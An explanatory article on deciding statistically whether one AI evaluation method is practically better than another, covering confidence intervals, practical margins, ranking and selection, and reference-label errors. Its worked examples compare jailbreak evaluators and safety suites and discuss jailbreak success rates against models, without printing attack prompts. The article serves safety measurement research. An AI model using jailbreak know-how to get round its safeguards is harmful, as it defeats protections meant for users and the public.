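# How to decide statistically whether one AI evaluation method is practically better than another

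## What is compared, and what "practically better" can mean

An evaluation method is a procedure that turns an AI model's behaviour into a score or a verdict. Developers use these methods to help decide whether a model is ready for release, and safety researchers use them to measure how often a model gives dangerous help. For many purposes, there are several methods that give different results, so people have to choose between them. Any comparison of two methods uses a limited number of items, so one may look better by chance. Even a real difference can be too small to change what anyone does. One method is practically better than another when it is better by more than a margin that the people comparing them fixed in advance.

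### Kinds of evaluation method

A benchmark scorer uses a rule to mark a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. For HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, the scorer runs the model's program for each problem and counts the problem as solved if the program passes the tests. Many answers can't be marked by a rule like this, so to grade replies to open questions, researchers often use a second language model as an automated judge that returns, say, a mark between 0 and 100. A safety test suite measures how often a model complies with a collection of harmful requests, such as Do-Not-Answer. These kinds of method overlap, since a safety test suite usually needs a judge to read the replies.

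Running a model on all N items of a benchmark is expensive, so an estimator predicts the model's average score over all N from its results on only k items, where k is far smaller than N (*Scales++*, 2025). Some estimators group similar items into clusters, and others fit a statistical model of how hard each item is, according to the overview in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026).

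Most statistical writing about AI evaluation compares models on a fixed benchmark. Comparing evaluators (evaluation methods that label single responses, for example as safe or unsafe) requires a set of trusted reference labels, usually from human annotators. A natural quality score for an evaluator is the share of items on which it agrees with those labels. The arithmetic for comparing models then carries over almost unchanged, with "the evaluator matched the reference label" in place of "the model answered correctly".

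Instruments differ in quality, sometimes greatly. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of language models' apparent errors on popular benchmarks. Faults in the benchmark caused none of these errors on some benchmarks but 93% of them on one.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared 30 benchmarks by dividing the spread of scores between models (the signal) by the variation in a single model's score near the end of its training (the noise). Benchmarks with a higher ratio were better for predicting from small models which of two training datasets will produce the better large model, a prediction developers care about. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often that prediction was correct. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language models as judges by their agreement with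 human graders and placed 27 in its top tier, so a user still has to choose among those.

### Six jailbreak evaluators

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model fulfil a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Studies of jailbreaks produce thousands of replies, too many for experts to read, so an evaluator decides which attempts succeeded, and the published success rate depends on which evaluator the researchers picked. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six common ones against the same human labels:

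- HarmBench is a dedicated classifier, trained to recognise whether a reply shows a specified harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a general-purpose language model for one overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks for three things, all of which must hold: the reply adds something of substance, it gives some of the requested information or shows willingness to, and it stays relevant to the original question.
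- StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates other replies on how convincing and how specific they are.
- JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.
- JailMeter first extracts the parts of the reply that bear on the request, then judges those parts.

Every method except HarmBench needs a general-purpose language model as its judge. Mu used the same model for the other five, so that differences between them would reflect the procedure and not the model.

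The human labels came from two existing datasets. JailbreakQR holds 400 prompt-reply pairs. Three annotators labelled each pair as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial success as success. JailMeter-Eva holds 330 pairs, 73 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. It leaves out plain refusals, so it concentrates on the harder cases. Neither dataset is entirely neutral, because the developers of JADES built JailbreakQR and the developers of JailMeter built JailMeter-Eva.

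On the 400 pairs, JADES agreed with the human label 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. These rounded percentages correspond to about 369, 358 and 353 pairs, so JADES matched the human label on about eleven more pairs than StrongReject. On the 330 pairs, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time and StrongReject 93.0%, a difference of about seven pairs. Mu concludes that JADES performs best overall, but reports no confidence interval, no significance test, and no count of the pairs on which one evaluator matched the human label and another did not. Whether a difference of eleven pairs out of 400 is large depends on how much such differences vary by chance.

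### Estimates, standard errors and significance

The 92.3% is an estimate. A user of JADES wants to know its true quality score, meaning its rate of agreement over the whole population of replies that the 400 stand for. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions in this way, as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Another draw of 400 would give a somewhat different percentage. The standard error measures how far such percentages typically stray from the true score, and for a share p of n independent items it is

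√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For JADES, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 89.6% to 94.9%. Over many repeated draws, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true score. StrongReject's interval runs from about 86.5% to 92.5%, so the two overlap.

Whether the two evaluators' confidence intervals overlap settles little, so the difference between their scores needs its own interval. JADES led by 2.75 points on the reconstructed counts. If the two evaluators had judged separate sets of 400 items, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points and the 95% interval would run from −1.2 to +6.7. But both judged the same items, which usually narrows the interval because an item that is hard for one evaluator tends to be hard for the other. Calculating an interval that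 accounts for this requires the item-by-item results.

A difference is statistically significant when the data would be surprising if there were no true difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) explains that a small p-value means such data would be extremely unlikely under the null hypothesis, while a large one means chance could easily have produced them. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which for a comparison like this one amounts to a 95% interval that excludes zero. On the separate-sets calculation, the p-value for JADES against StrongReject is about 0.18. This does not mean there is an 18% chance that the two evaluators are equally good. *A Review of and Best Practices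 for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) repeats the American Statistical Association's warnings against that reading and against treating a p-value as a measure of the size or importance of a difference.

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of items. A typical test statistic is the average difference divided by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For any fixed difference, however small, this statistic grows with the square root of n. Suppose two evaluators' true agreement rates differ by 0.2 points, or two replies in a thousand, and on 4% of items exactly one of them matches the reference label. With 400 items, the standard error of the difference is a full point, so a gap of 0.2 is too small to detect. With 100,000 items, the standard error is 0.06 points. If the sample shows the true gap of 0.2, that is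 more than three standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.002. The difference is real, but hardly anyone would change evaluators over it. For this reason, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science researchers, recommends that authors put the size of an effect first and the p-value last.

Small tests have the opposite problem, because even a large difference may not be statistically significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% interval extends nearly 8 points in each direction. Miller illustrates the effect with two invented models. On a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, one model leads by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8, which is significant. On HumanEval, the other model leads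 by 3.1 points, but the interval runs from −1.0 to 7.2, so this larger lead could be luck. The models may still differ in programming ability, but the test is too small to establish whether they do.

### The practical margin and the four claims

For making a decision, it is better to compare the difference in quality score with a practical margin, δ, than with zero. The practical margin is the smallest difference that would change what somebody does, and it is fixed before the results are in. Williams gives one point of accuracy as an example of a difference that a researcher might treat as no difference.

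Even after choosing a margin, people use "practically better" and "best" for different claims. Let θ_A and θ_B denote the true quality scores of methods A and B.

- Superiority by a margin: A beats B by more than δ, or θ_A − θ_B > δ. The null hypothesis is that A's lead is δ or less, and the data have to overturn it.
- Equivalence: A and B differ by less than δ in either direction, or |θ_A − θ_B| < δ. The null hypothesis is now that they differ by δ or more. Failing to find a difference is therefore no proof of equivalence, which needs positive evidence of its own, as *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) points out. A weaker, one-sided relative is non-inferiority, the claim that A is worse than B by less than δ, if it is worse at all.
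- Correct selection: a procedure picks the best of several methods with a stated probability, say 95%, provided that the best leads all the others by at least δ.
- Good selection: a procedure picks a method within δ of the best with a stated probability, whatever the true scores are.

Superiority and equivalence are claims about two particular methods and are either true or false, whereas guarantees of correct selection or good selection describe how often a procedure succeeds over repeated use.

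No finite number of items can guarantee a 95% chance of selecting the best method for every gap, however small. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) explains why. As the gap between the best two methods shrinks to zero, the probability of selecting each one changes smoothly. At zero, the two probabilities can add up to at most one, so they cannot both be 95%. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer solved this problem by restricting the guarantee to cases where the best method leads by at least δ. Differences smaller than δ form what is now called the indifference zone, within which the user does not mind which method is selected.

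A guarantee of good selection applies even when the top methods are close, and it is stronger than a guarantee of correct selection. If the best method leads by more than δ, it is the only method within δ of the best, so a good selection is also a correct one. Bechhofer's guarantee of correct selection does not ensure good selection, because it does not apply when two methods are close together at the top. If a third method is clearly worse, a procedure that satisfies Bechhofer's guarantee may still pick it too often. Hong and colleagues cite counterexamples in which procedures that guarantee correct selection fail to guarantee good selection.

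To see how the claims differ, suppose three evaluators have true agreement rates of 90% (A), 89% (B) and 86% (C), and the margin is 2 points.

| Claim | What follows for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Superiority by a margin, A over B | False: A leads by only 1 point |
| Equivalence of A and B | True: they differ by less than 2 points |
| Correct selection at 95% | No promise: A's lead over B falls inside the indifference zone |
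| Good selection at 95% | The procedure must pick A or B at least 95% of the time |

Now suppose somebody labels 400 items and takes whichever evaluator scores highest. If exactly one of A and B is right on 10% of items, and exactly one of A and C on 12%, then A finishes ahead of B about 74% of the time and C finishes ahead of A about 1% of the time. The user ends up with the true best in roughly three runs out of four, which looks poor. But the user ends up with A or B in about 99 runs out of 100, and somebody who does not care about differences under 2 points has no cause for complaint. (A real guarantee of good selection would have to hold for every other set of true scores as well.)

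A and B are equivalent, but the same 400 items could not establish this. The standard error of their difference is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, well beyond the margin. With 100,000 items and an observed difference of 1 point, the interval would run from 0.8 to 1.2. It would exclude zero and lie inside the margin, so A would be both significantly better than B and practically equivalent to it.

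JADES leads StrongReject by 2.75 points, which is more than the same margin of 2 points, but the separate-sets calculation doesn't establish either that JADES is superior by the margin or that the two are equivalent. The interval runs from −1.2 to +6.7, so it includes some differences above the margin and others within it.

### Ranking and selection, and how much of it has reached AI evaluation

Ranking and selection grew out of the crop and drug trials of the mid-twentieth century. Researchers who had shown that several grains or treatments did not all perform alike still had to decide which was best. Physical trials took a long time, so the early procedures worked in batches. Hong and colleagues recount that, from the 1990s, computer simulation made it easy to collect samples one at a time, and procedures for deciding as the samples arrive became the norm.

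Nobody appears to have applied the full approach to evaluation methods yet, though several groups have used parts of it. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses techniques from a close relative of ranking and selection in machine learning to rank models, directing human graders towards the strongest ones as results come in. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* (2024) use ranking and selection to choose how to prompt or configure a language model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses the probability of correct selection to evaluate a single judge, which picked the best of four replies to a prompt 31.6% of the time. The alternatives in that study are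 the replies, and the judge selects among them.

Two studies come closer because they compare evaluators. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) tests whether language models track human ratings of readability significantly better than traditional formulas do, but sets no margin. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive automated judges are to the wording of their instructions, treats changes of less than 0.02 in its score as not practically meaningful. The researchers openly state that they chose this threshold after they had the first judge's results. On three of the four tasks, roughly half of the individual comparisons had too little data to detect an effect of the reported size.

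## Choosing the quality score and the reference it relies on

The comparison of JADES with StrongReject used agreement with human labels as its quality score. Using a different score can change which method wins. It also changes what the margin δ means, because two points of agreement and two points of false positive rate have different consequences. So people need to choose the score before they set δ, and the right choice depends on what they will use the evaluator for.

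### Scores for yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose an evaluator labels each reply as harmful or harmless. Comparing its verdicts with the reference labels gives four counts: harmful replies that it flagged (true positives, TP) or missed (false negatives, FN), and harmless replies that it passed (true negatives, TN) or flagged (false positives, FP). The usual quality scores combine these counts in different ways:

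- Agreement, or accuracy, is (TP + TN) divided by the number of items.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful replies that the evaluator caught.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless replies that it flagged.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged replies that really are harmful.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and makes no use of the true negatives.
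- Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the agreement and c is the agreement that would arise if the evaluator gave out the same number of "harmful" verdicts at random.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless replies that the evaluator passed.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated judges that labelled the same 1,000 replies, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless replies. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The table gives the scores calculated from these counts.

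| Quality score | Judge A | Judge B | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75.9% | 56.6% | A |
| False positive rate | 14.5% | 7.5% | B |
| Agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | B |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | B |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% | A |

Agreement treats every error alike, so B's 64 fewer false alarms outweigh A's 16 extra catches. When violations are this rare, agreement can be very misleading, because a rule that called every reply harmless would agree with 91.7% of the labels and beat both judges. The ranking also depends on how common violations are. With the same error rates, A would have the higher agreement in any dataset where violations made up more than about 27% of the replies.

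Which error matters more depends on how the evaluation method is used. Mu reports false positive rates because each false positive counts a failed attack as a success, which inflates published success rates. A team that screens replies for dangerous content may care more about recall. In Mu's comparison, JADES led on all five reported scores, so the choice of score affects only the size of its lead.

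Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a particular use, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. Let x be the true share of a model's replies that are violations, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's recall and false positive rate. The judge will on average report a share of

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x).

If two models' true shares differ by Δx, their reported shares differ by (TPR − FPR) · Δx. TPR − FPR is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. J is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 6 points with A and 5 with B.

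Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. In 75.2% of cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five models, compared with 67.5% for agreement and 61.7% for F1.

The argument from J accounts for the size of the signal but not the noise. With a fixed number of replies, the standard error of a reported share y is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), and a judge that raises more false alarms has a larger y. Dividing J by √(y(1 − y)) gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B when 8.3% of replies are violations, so the two judges are almost equally good at telling models apart. When only 1% are violations, B is slightly better, at 1.81 against 1.71 for A. The simulation drew the models' violation rates between 1% and 50%, so very rare behaviours had little influence on its result.

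Collot and colleagues reject kappa because it falls towards zero when one class is rare, and because correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known. The second reason is weaker for most evaluators of AI, because their reference labels are human judgements rather than known truths.

### Scores for graded judgements

Many evaluators return a mark, in which case the reference is a set of human marks. Researchers in machine translation have worked on this case for two decades, because they need to know which automatic metric (a program that marks translations) best stands in for human graders. The usual quality score is Pearson's correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when the metric's marks, plotted against the human marks, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

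How well an evaluation method correlates with human scores can depend heavily on the unit of observation. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, gives the example of BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human scores is above 0.9 when each observation is a translation system's average, but below 0.5 when each is a single sentence. BLEU may therefore be adequate for ranking systems but useless for rejecting individual bad translations. Correlation also does not reflect a constant error. An evaluator that marks every reply 20 points too high can still have r = 1, but the error would be serious if somebody releases models that score above a fixed threshold.

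Two metrics' correlations with the same human scores are not independent estimates, since they share a variable. Williams' test, which dates from 1959 and has nothing to do with the author of the 2026 review, takes this into account. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, and n the number of observations. The test statistic is

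t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) ) / √( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³ ),

where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃. Under the null hypothesis of equal correlations, it approximately follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose two metrics correlate with human scores at 0.95 and 0.90 over 14 systems. If they correlate with each other at 0.90, the two-sided p-value is about 0.24. If they correlate with each other at 0.97, it is about 0.045, because most of the luck in the choice of systems then affects both metrics alike. The test is against a difference of zero and not against δ.

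The test often does not identify a single winner. In the 2017 round of an annual competition for translation metrics, nine metrics shared first place for Chinese to English because no metric significantly outperformed any of them.

People mostly use such metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so the competition later adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as the human graders. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, object that this measure ignores how confident each ranking is. They propose soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether the metric's scores support the same level of confidence as the human scores about which system is better.

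For each pair of systems, they swap the two systems' scores at random, sentence by sentence, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system leads by at least as much as it really did. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that the second is, and 0.5 means that the scores cannot separate them. Each pair then contributes

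1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|,

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. If the human scores give 0.01 and the metric gives 0.40, the metric has picked the right winner with little confidence. Pairwise accuracy gives full credit, while the soft version gives 0.61. If the human scores give 0.45 and the metric gives 0.55, both find the systems nearly tied. Pairwise accuracy gives nothing, but the soft version gives 0.90.

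Pairwise accuracy can also take only a few values. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so the score moves in steps of 1.1 points, and a margin smaller than one step is meaningless. On English-to-German data from 2022, 21 metrics shared 11 distinct scores. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own score, and across six datasets it raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average. It also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems.

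A stable score that separates metrics well can still favour the wrong ones, and there is no known true ranking of metrics to check it against. Soft pairwise accuracy also depends on the size of the test. With enough sentences, nearly every p-value moves to 0 or 1, and the score becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. Two metrics' soft scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed on the same systems and sentences.

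### Comparing whole benchmarks and safety suites

An evaluator that labels single replies yields one observation per reply, so a few hundred labelled replies give a few hundred observations. A benchmark yields one score per model, and adding questions makes that score more precise without adding models. Testing whether one benchmark orders or separates models better than another therefore requires many models, and researchers often have a few dozen at most. The metric studies have the same limit. Thompson and colleagues had 12 to 15 translation systems for each pair of languages.

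Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, scored 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge using 11 models from four families. They computed three quality scores for each benchmark:

- Ranking consistency is the average correlation between the benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. The correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.
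- Discriminability measures how far apart the models' scores are. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than 0.02, which Qian and colleagues chose as the smallest meaningful difference.
- Capability alignment penalises questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller model of the same family gets right. If such inversions make up a share v of the comparisons, the score is e^(−12v).

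They also combined the three into an overall score. The results for four of the benchmarks show how differently the same benchmark can fare:

| Benchmark | Ranking consistency | Discriminability | Capability alignment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
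| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 has the best combined score of all 15 benchmarks but the worst ranking consistency. Qian and colleagues then kept only the best 35% of the questions. The shortened benchmarks gave almost the same model ranking as the full ones (τ = 0.93), and three models not used to select the questions moved by one place on average.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and swapping the order of one pair changes τ by 0.036. The five reasoning benchmarks have ranking consistencies between 0.71 and 0.79, so the highest and lowest differ by only about two swapped pairs. The 11 models are also closely related, so they provide less information than 11 unrelated models would.

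The definitions have weaknesses too. A benchmark scores higher on ranking consistency if it resembles its peers, even if it shares their faults, and lower if it measures something new. Discriminability doesn't test whether the gaps between models are larger than chance would produce. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, which is enough to count as a meaningful difference. Very hard or very easy benchmarks may get high capability alignment automatically, because an inversion occurs only when a small model succeeds where a larger one fails. It would therefore be risky to declare one benchmark practically better than another because of a few hundredths on any of these scales.

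Safety suites are usually small as well. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports that commonly used ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 150 prompts, a model's score is about as uncertain as one on HumanEval's 164 problems. With that much noise, a suite will often put two models in the wrong order. The noise also makes comparisons between suites less certain, in addition to the uncertainty from having few models.

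### Testing a safety score without labels

Some evaluations have no reference labels. For example, a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare models for its own services has no labelled safety benchmark in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a safety test on models already known to differ in safety. It compares models that have ordinary safety training with "abliterated" versions of them, which have similar abilities but no longer refuse harmful requests. A working safety test should score the originals higher.

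Gautam and colleagues' test, SimpleAudit, uses one language model as an auditor to question the target model, and another as a judge to grade the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. They validated it on eight Norwegian scenarios, with targets of three sizes and ten runs of each combination of target, auditor and judge. They measured separation by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the safe model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. A test that couldn't tell the two models apart would get 0.5. SimpleAudit got between 0.89 and 1.00 with all the auditors and judges they considered reliable.

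They also checked whether the scores depended mainly on the target. In an analysis of variance, the target had a partial η² of 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain.) They then checked whether scores settle down over repeated runs. For safe targets, a single run's score was on average 8.3 points away from the ten-run mean, and the mean of nine runs was 0.9 points away.

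The second figure makes the reference look more reliable than it is. It compares nine of the ten runs with a reference made from all ten, so the gap would be small for any test. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, an average gap of 8.3 points for a single run implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the mean of ten fresh runs. That is large compared with some of the 5- to 20-point differences the test is meant to detect, although a pack with more scenarios should vary less.

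Detecting a known contrast works better as an entry requirement for an evaluation method than as a quality score for choosing between methods. Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, on the same contrast. At least one of Petri's 38 scores separated the safe and abliterated models with an AUROC above 0.99. Both tools therefore passed, and the contrast was too easy to show which was better. A buyer usually has to choose between models that differ much less. When Gautam and colleagues used a frontier model as the auditor, it pushed even the safe models towards failure, and the differences between them collapsed.

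Their results also show why it is not enough to check how a judge ranks models. A judge can rank them correctly while regularly marking severe failures as minor. They therefore counted how often a local judge gave a "low" or "pass" grade to a case that a frontier model had rated critical or high. The smallest judge did so in 44% of cases and the two largest local judges in about 10%, compared with 4% when the frontier model graded the cases again. These figures use the frontier model's grades as the reference, so they assume those grades are right.

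### When the reference labels are wrong

Human labels contain errors as well, and the effect on a comparison depends on whether the evaluators share them. Let a be the probability that evaluator A's verdict is true, and let e be the probability that the reference label is wrong. Suppose first that the reference is equally likely to be wrong whether or not A is right. A then matches the reference when both are right, with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. (With only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts must be the same.) A's expected agreement is

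a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

The same formula holds for evaluator B, whose probability of being right is b. The e terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves an expected difference of

(a − b)(1 − 2e).

Independent errors therefore shrink the difference between the methods but don't change their order. If 5% of labels are wrong, the observed difference is 0.9 times the true one, so JADES's observed lead of 2.75 points would correspond to a true lead of about 3.06. If 10% are wrong, the true lead would be about 3.44. Ignoring the shrinkage makes superiority by a margin a little harder to establish, but it makes equivalence too easy to establish, because the observed difference is closer to zero than the true one.

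Shared errors are more dangerous. Let u_A and u_B be the shares of mislabelled items on which A and B make the same mistake as the reference. The expected difference in agreement is then

(a − b) + 2e(u_A − u_B).

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge 1,000 items, 50 of which have the wrong reference label. Each evaluator is right on 875 of the 950 correctly labelled items. On the 50 mislabelled items, A repeats the reference's mistake 5 times and is right 45 times, while B repeats it 25 times and is right 25 times. A is therefore right on 920 items in total and B on 900, but A matches the reference on 880 items and B on 900. Scoring against the reference makes B appear 2 percentage points better than A, when it is actually 2 points worse.

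More data of the same kind cannot correct this. It only narrows the confidence interval around −2 instead of the true value of +2, so with 100,000 items the researchers would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

Shared errors are likely when the reference comes from a language model related to one of the evaluators, or when the same people designed the evaluator and the dataset, as with JADES and JailbreakQR. If 5% of JailbreakQR's labels were wrong and JADES repeated those errors 27.5 percentage points more often than StrongReject did, shared errors could explain the whole observed lead. Mu acknowledges the risk and gives more weight to results that hold on both datasets. JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, ahead of JailMeter, which has the same developers as that dataset. This is evidence against a strong advantage for evaluators on their own developers' datasets, but the two sets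 of labels could still have errors in common.

High agreement among annotators does not rule out errors of this kind, because people following the same flawed instructions can agree on the wrong label. The three annotators of JailbreakQR had a Krippendorff's α of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but α measures only whether annotators agree with one another.

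When labels are yes-or-no, experts can correct the comparison between two evaluators by rechecking only the replies on which the evaluators disagree. If both give a reply the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the reply doesn't affect the difference in agreement, whatever its true label is. If they disagree on 10% of 400 replies, experts need to recheck 40 labels, ideally without knowing which evaluator gave which verdict. This shortcut doesn't work for recall or balanced accuracy, which also depend on how many replies in the dataset have each true label.

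### Whether both numbers measure the same thing

Even a correct label depends on a definition of what the evaluator should detect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. They argue that comparing two such rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure them accurately (measurement validity). A statistically significant difference does not guarantee either condition.

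Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one called GCG. The study sampled 392 replies to each request for the new method and looked for at least one success, but sampled only one reply for GCG. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

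Even when the definitions match, a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge raises more false alarms on the first model's replies and misses more successes in the second's, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%. This also undermines the case for balanced accuracy, since the derivation of J assumed that a judge's error rates are the same for every model.

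Comparing evaluators avoids much of the problem. All six jailbreak evaluators labelled the same replies, so none had easier requests or more attempts. But the definition of success is still a problem. JailbreakRadar counts even indirect, incomplete or fictionalised help as a success, while StrongReject gives vague replies lower scores. If Mu had counted partial successes as failures, some labels would have changed, and an evaluator built for a stricter rule might have done better. JADES's lead therefore supports the claim that it reproduces these labels better. Whether it also detects harm better depends on whether the labels match the user's idea of harm.

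The argument applies fully to safety suites, because two suites contain different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A suite of such prompts could still separate models widely and rank them consistently, so it could do well on scores like those in *Benchmark²*. Beyer and colleagues add that developers disagree about what is harmful, and that the widely used AdvBench suite contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Before comparing two suites, someone has to decide which behaviour both should measure and check that their prompts call for it.

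Even then, both suites have to use the same setup. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model under five reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as numerical precision and the template around the prompt. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A difference of that size between two suites could come entirely from how each team ran the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each jailbreak method, and evaluators' results should be reported the same way. The replies in JailbreakQR come from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all models from 2023. An evaluator that performs best on these replies could do worse than others on replies from a newer model that fails in different ways, and detecting this would require labelled replies from the newer model.

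## Setting the practical margin before the results are seen

The practical margin depends on what the comparison is for, so two teams comparing the same two evaluators may have good reasons to use different margins. Each margin has to be in the units of the quantity the team is comparing, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out.

### Deriving the margin from the decision

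Suppose a company uses evaluator B and is considering a switch to evaluator A. Let S be the cost of switching, N the number of replies that A will label before the company replaces it, and c the average cost of a wrong label. If A's share of correct labels is higher than B's by d, the switch saves N · c · d. It pays for itself only when

d > S / (N · c).

The right-hand side is the margin, δ. If switching costs $1,000, A will label 100,000 replies, and each wrong label costs 50 cents of staff time, δ is 2 percentage points. With a million replies and the same costs, δ would be 0.2 points.

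This calculation gives misses and false alarms the same cost. If their costs differ, let x be the true share of harmful replies, Δr the gain in recall and Δf the fall in the false positive rate. The saving per reply is then

x · Δr · (cost of a miss) + (1 − x) · Δf · (cost of a false alarm),

and the company compares it with S/N, which is 1 cent here. If 10% of replies are harmful, a false alarm costs 50 cents and a miss costs $20, the switch pays for itself with half a point of extra recall or a fall of 2.2 points in the false positive rate.

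The same reasoning applies to setting a non-inferiority margin when the new method is cheaper but may be slightly worse. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected intravenous treatment to fail in 5% of patients. They would accept a failure rate of up to 10% for oral treatment because it lets patients leave hospital earlier.

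Researchers who publish attack success rates are concerned instead with how far an evaluator's errors distort the reported rate. That rate is recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate). If the true rate is 10% and recall is 90%, the reported rate is 9% + 5.4% = 14.4% for an evaluator with a 6% false positive rate, and 9% + 10.8% = 19.8% for one with a 12% false positive rate. A developer that released only models scoring below 15% would release this model if it used the first evaluator, but not if it used the second.

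Suppose readers can tolerate a difference of 2 points in the reported rate. If the two evaluators have the same recall, their reported rates differ by (1 − x) · Δf, so the margin on the false positive rate is 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2 points. The actual gap of 6 points is well above that. If the evaluators differ only in recall, the margin on recall is 2 / 0.1, or 20 points, because only 10% of replies are harmful. The company for which each miss costs $20 needed the reverse, a tighter margin on recall than on the false positive rate.

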